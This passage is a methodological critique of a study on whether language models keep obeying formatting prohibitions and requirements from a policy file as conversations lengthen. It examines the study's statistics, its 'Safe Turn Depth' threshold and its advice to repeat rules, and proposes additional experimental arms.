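The neutral arm is also evidence against token volume as the explanation. Gamage calculates that volume accounts for 38% of the effect of the tool descriptions in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The neutral descriptions averaged 620 tokens, 29% more than the tool descriptions, so this comparison should, if anything, overstate the effect of volume. Gamage's later conference abstract says that token volume alone does not drive the effect, but also that the rules lose a competition for attention against "growing context volume".

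The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because Gamage ran the neutral arm only on Gemini and Llama. For those two models, the paper reports only the share of replies that broke at least one of the eight rules, so the neutral arm provides no evidence about prohibitions in particular. The evidence on prohibitions comes from other models, which never received the neutral text.

The effect that Gamage divides up is also small. Averaged over the six depths, the tool descriptions raised the share of replies with a violation by about 13 percentage points in Gemini and 7 in Llama. The margins of error are about 10 and 9 points even if every trial is independent, so the tool descriptions may have had no effect in Llama.

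Gamage attributes the remaining 62% to 100% to the meaning of the tool descriptions, but this is just the share that the neutral text did not reproduce, so it could include the effect of offering the model 20 more tools. NVIDIA, whose service ran Mistral for the experiment, recommends a limited set of tools in its model card, *mistral large 3 675b instruct 2512*. This suggests that a large set could cause problems apart from its length.

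### Whether prohibitions fade and requirements persist

The paper's summary says that compliance with prohibitions falls from 73% to 33% between turns 5 and 16. Those figures are for one prohibition in one model. Here are all eight rules for Mistral without added text:

| Rule | Type | Turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with "STATUS:" | Requirement | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | Requirement | 100% | 100% |
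| End with an audit tag | Requirement | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | Prohibition | 73% | 20% |
| No code blocks | Prohibition | 100% | 53% |
| No headers | Prohibition | 100% | 87% |
| No first person | Prohibition | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | Prohibition | 100% | 100% |

Compliance falls sharply for two of the five prohibitions and barely for the other three. The average across all five still drops from 95% to 71%. In Qwen, only compliance with the bullet-point ban falls much. In Nemotron, it drops between turns 5 and 10 and then fluctuates without a trend. Per-rule results exist for only four models, so the experiment can't show how common this pattern is among the other eight.

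The policy file words the bullet-point rule as "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points," which is a requirement as well as a prohibition. The checker counts any line that starts with a hyphen or an asterisk followed by a space. It would therefore count a list item copied from a configuration file, and the request for specific details might encourage such copying.

#### A test of the wrong difference

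Gamage cites a *p*-value below 10⁻³³ for Mistral as evidence that prohibitions decay. The value comes from a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares failures of prohibitions and requirements at the same depth and then combines the depths. The test would give an equally small *p*-value if compliance with the prohibitions were low from the start and never fell.

It also treats the replies as independent, although every trial used the same debugging scenario and the same request at temperature zero. Another scenario might give quite different rates.

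In Qwen and Nemotron, the difference seems to go the other way. Averaging the published rates over both arms and all depths gives these failure rates:

| Model | Requirements broken | Prohibitions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 2% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 23% | 17% |
| Nemotron 120B | 17% | 11% |

Gamage reports that all three differ in the predicted direction. But the test statistic has no sign, so it doesn't show the direction of a difference, and a simple version of the test on the Qwen averages gives about 11, close to the published 10.9. So the published result for Qwen probably reflects requirements failing more often. The main reason is the audit tag, which Qwen included in only 17% to 47% of its summaries.

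A better test of decay is whether the gap between the two kinds of rule widens with depth. In Mistral, each further turn multiplied the odds of breaking a prohibition by 1.11 relative to the odds of breaking a requirement (*p* = 0.040). That supports Gamage's claim, but much less strongly than the headline figure appears to. The gap also widened in Nemotron, but partly because Nemotron got better at following the requirements. Without added text, it included the incident number in 37% of summaries at turn 5 and 100% at turn 25.

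#### The comparison by difficulty

Gamage argues that difficulty can't explain the results because a hard requirement (the incident number) was still followed where a hard prohibition (the bullet-point ban) was not. The labels "hard" and "easy" seem to be Gamage's own judgment, since the paper doesn't report measuring how difficult these rules are. Copying a short code into a summary is arguably much easier than writing a long technical summary without bullets.

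The results for the easy pair of instructions don't fit the theory. At turn 25 with the tool descriptions, Nemotron added the audit tag 67% of the time and avoided "however" 100% of the time. Qwen's rates were 37% and 90%, and the other two models scored 100% on both.

A model's habits may affect compliance more than whether the rule is a prohibition. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed more than 99% of the constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, and that compliance was 9.3 points lower for constraints that went against it. It also found requirements easier to follow than prohibitions, presumably because a prohibition means suppressing something the model was about to do. Bullets, code blocks and headers are all natural in a technical summary, and "however" is easy to avoid, but Mistral mostly followed the ban on headers.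 A no-constraint baseline would show which of these habits the models have.

### The 50% threshold

Gamage turns the decline into a "Safe Turn Depth", defined as the turn at which compliance with the bullet-point ban falls to 50% in the arm with tool descriptions. The calculation draws a straight line between the measured depths on either side of 50%. For Mistral, these are turn 10 at 53% and turn 13 at 37%:

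10 + (0.53 − 0.50) / (0.53 − 0.37) × 3 = 10.6 turns

This matches the paper. It fits either arm, because both have the same rates at turns 10 and 13. With the tool descriptions, however, compliance was already 50% at turn 5. Gamage's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns.

For Qwen, the paper gives 7.1 turns. With the tool descriptions, Qwen's compliance was only 10% at turn 5 and never rose above 13%, so there is no crossing to calculate. The published number fits the arm without added text, where compliance fell from 60% at turn 5 to 37% (11 of 30 replies) at turn 10:

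5 + (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.367) × 5 = 7.1 turns

The paper lists Nemotron's threshold as more than 25 turns because the compliance rate was too noisy to give a clean crossing. This makes Nemotron look more reliable than it was. With the tool descriptions, it never obeyed the ban more than 43% of the time at any depth, so its compliance was already below the cutoff at the first measurement.

The word "safe" is misleading because half of the replies break the rule at the threshold. A developer who wants 95% compliance would need a much earlier limit, and Mistral was already below 95% at turn 5.

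### Diluted attention or self-reinforcement

Gamage favors the explanation that a prohibition has to override a habit in every reply, while the policy file gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Each time the model meets a requirement, it leaves a visible example that it can copy later, which doesn't happen when it avoids a bullet point.

Copying could also explain the whole pattern without any loss of attention. Each incident number makes the next one more likely, and each bulleted reply makes another bulleted reply more likely. Gamage replies that if copying fully explained why requirements survive, compliance with them would be high from turn 5, but for some requirements it started low.

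This argument isn't convincing, because a model needs some compliant replies before it can copy them. Self-reinforcement should therefore produce compliance rates that start low and rise, and several rates did. With the tool descriptions, Mistral's use of "STATUS:" rose from 73% at turn 5 to 93% at turn 10 and 100% at turn 25. Simple dilution of attention would lower those rates.

Qwen's audit tag is harder to explain by copying. Without added text, the tag appeared in 23% to 47% of summaries, with no upward trend. The rule requires every reply to end with the tag, and the checker looks for it there, so the tag is as visible as an incident number. This contradicts Gamage's suggestion that the rule differs because it leaves no visible trace.

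Gamage also argues that self-reinforcement can't explain why prohibitions weaken gradually and only in some models. Copying can explain both, since violations accumulate gradually and models differ greatly in how much they imitate earlier replies. Gamage concedes in the paper's limitations that a violation at turn 10 is still in view at turn 16 and may add to the measured decline, and calls separating the two explanations the main open question.

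Both may be partly right. Xiang had two small models continue prompts freely and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the prompt from a few words of the later text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It still identified the prompt's language 81% of the time for one model and 84% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the internal trace of the prompt's language faded almost as fast as the trace of a single changed word. Xiang concludes that the language survives because each new word continues a text already in that language. The test used only three scenes, but it shows how a prompt's direct influence can fade while its visible effects persist.

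Gamage used commercial interfaces that don't reveal attention weights, so the attention account is a hypothesis about these models. Even access to the attention weights might not show whether it is correct. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined failures to obey bans on particular words and found that attention was higher on the forbidden word than on "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes.

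### The advice to repeat the rules

Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral, and states in both versions of the paper's summary that repetition before the threshold restores compliance. But none of the three arms repeats the rules. In the section on remedies, Gamage derives the intervals from the thresholds and gives no compliance rate after a repetition.

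The advice may still be good, since reminders have worked well in some of the other experiments. But Qwen's results with the tool descriptions give reason to doubt the seven-turn interval. Its compliance was 10% at turn 5, three turns after it had read the rules. If compliance is that low so soon after each repetition, repeating the rules every seven turns would leave most replies breaking them.

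Kruthof's test with research proposals included a related remedy. In one arm, the models paused at checkpoints after the second and fourth turns to reflect on the brief. This lowered the rate of knowing violations for some models but not for others. Average adherence was 3.46 out of 4 with checkpoints and 3.45 without, although a different judge scored some of the runs with checkpoints. Asking a model to go over its constraints puts them back near the end of the conversation, though it isn't the same as having the user repeat them.

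### The missing arms

A few extra arms would settle most of these points. All of them need a score for each rule.

| Open point | Extra arm | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Does copying cause the decline in the bullet-point ban? | Scripted histories with no bullets or with bullets in every reply, at turns 5 and 25 | If compliance still falls when the history has no bullets, copying isn't the whole cause |
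| Does copying sustain the requirements? | A history in which no earlier reply includes the incident number | If the number disappears from the final summary, the earlier examples were sustaining it |
| Does the type of rule matter? | "Write every list as a numbered list" in place of "Never use bullet points", with the same checker | If both wordings decline equally, the distinction between prohibitions and requirements isn't the cause |
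| Does token volume matter? | Neutral text of exactly equal length for Mistral, Qwen and Nemotron, before the policy file in one arm and after it in another | A loss in both arms points to length, and a loss only when the text comes after the file points to distance |
| Do the rules change the replies at all? | The same conversation with a neutral file in place of the rules | Rules with equal compliance in both versions show nothing about decay |
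| Does repetition restore compliance? | The rules repeated every seven turns, and a placebo of equal length at the same points | A gain over the placebo shows that the content of the reminder matters |

The scripted histories should come first because they address the question Gamage leaves open. Robinette and colleagues have already shown how to build them. Deleting old replies, which helped in Sinha and colleagues' arithmetic task, would not work here because the policy file is among the oldest messages.

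Testing the first row of the table on Mistral, Qwen and Nemotron, with 200 replies in each arm at each depth, would take 2,400 replies, a little over half the size of the original study. The experimenter could spread the replies over several debugging scenarios instead of one.
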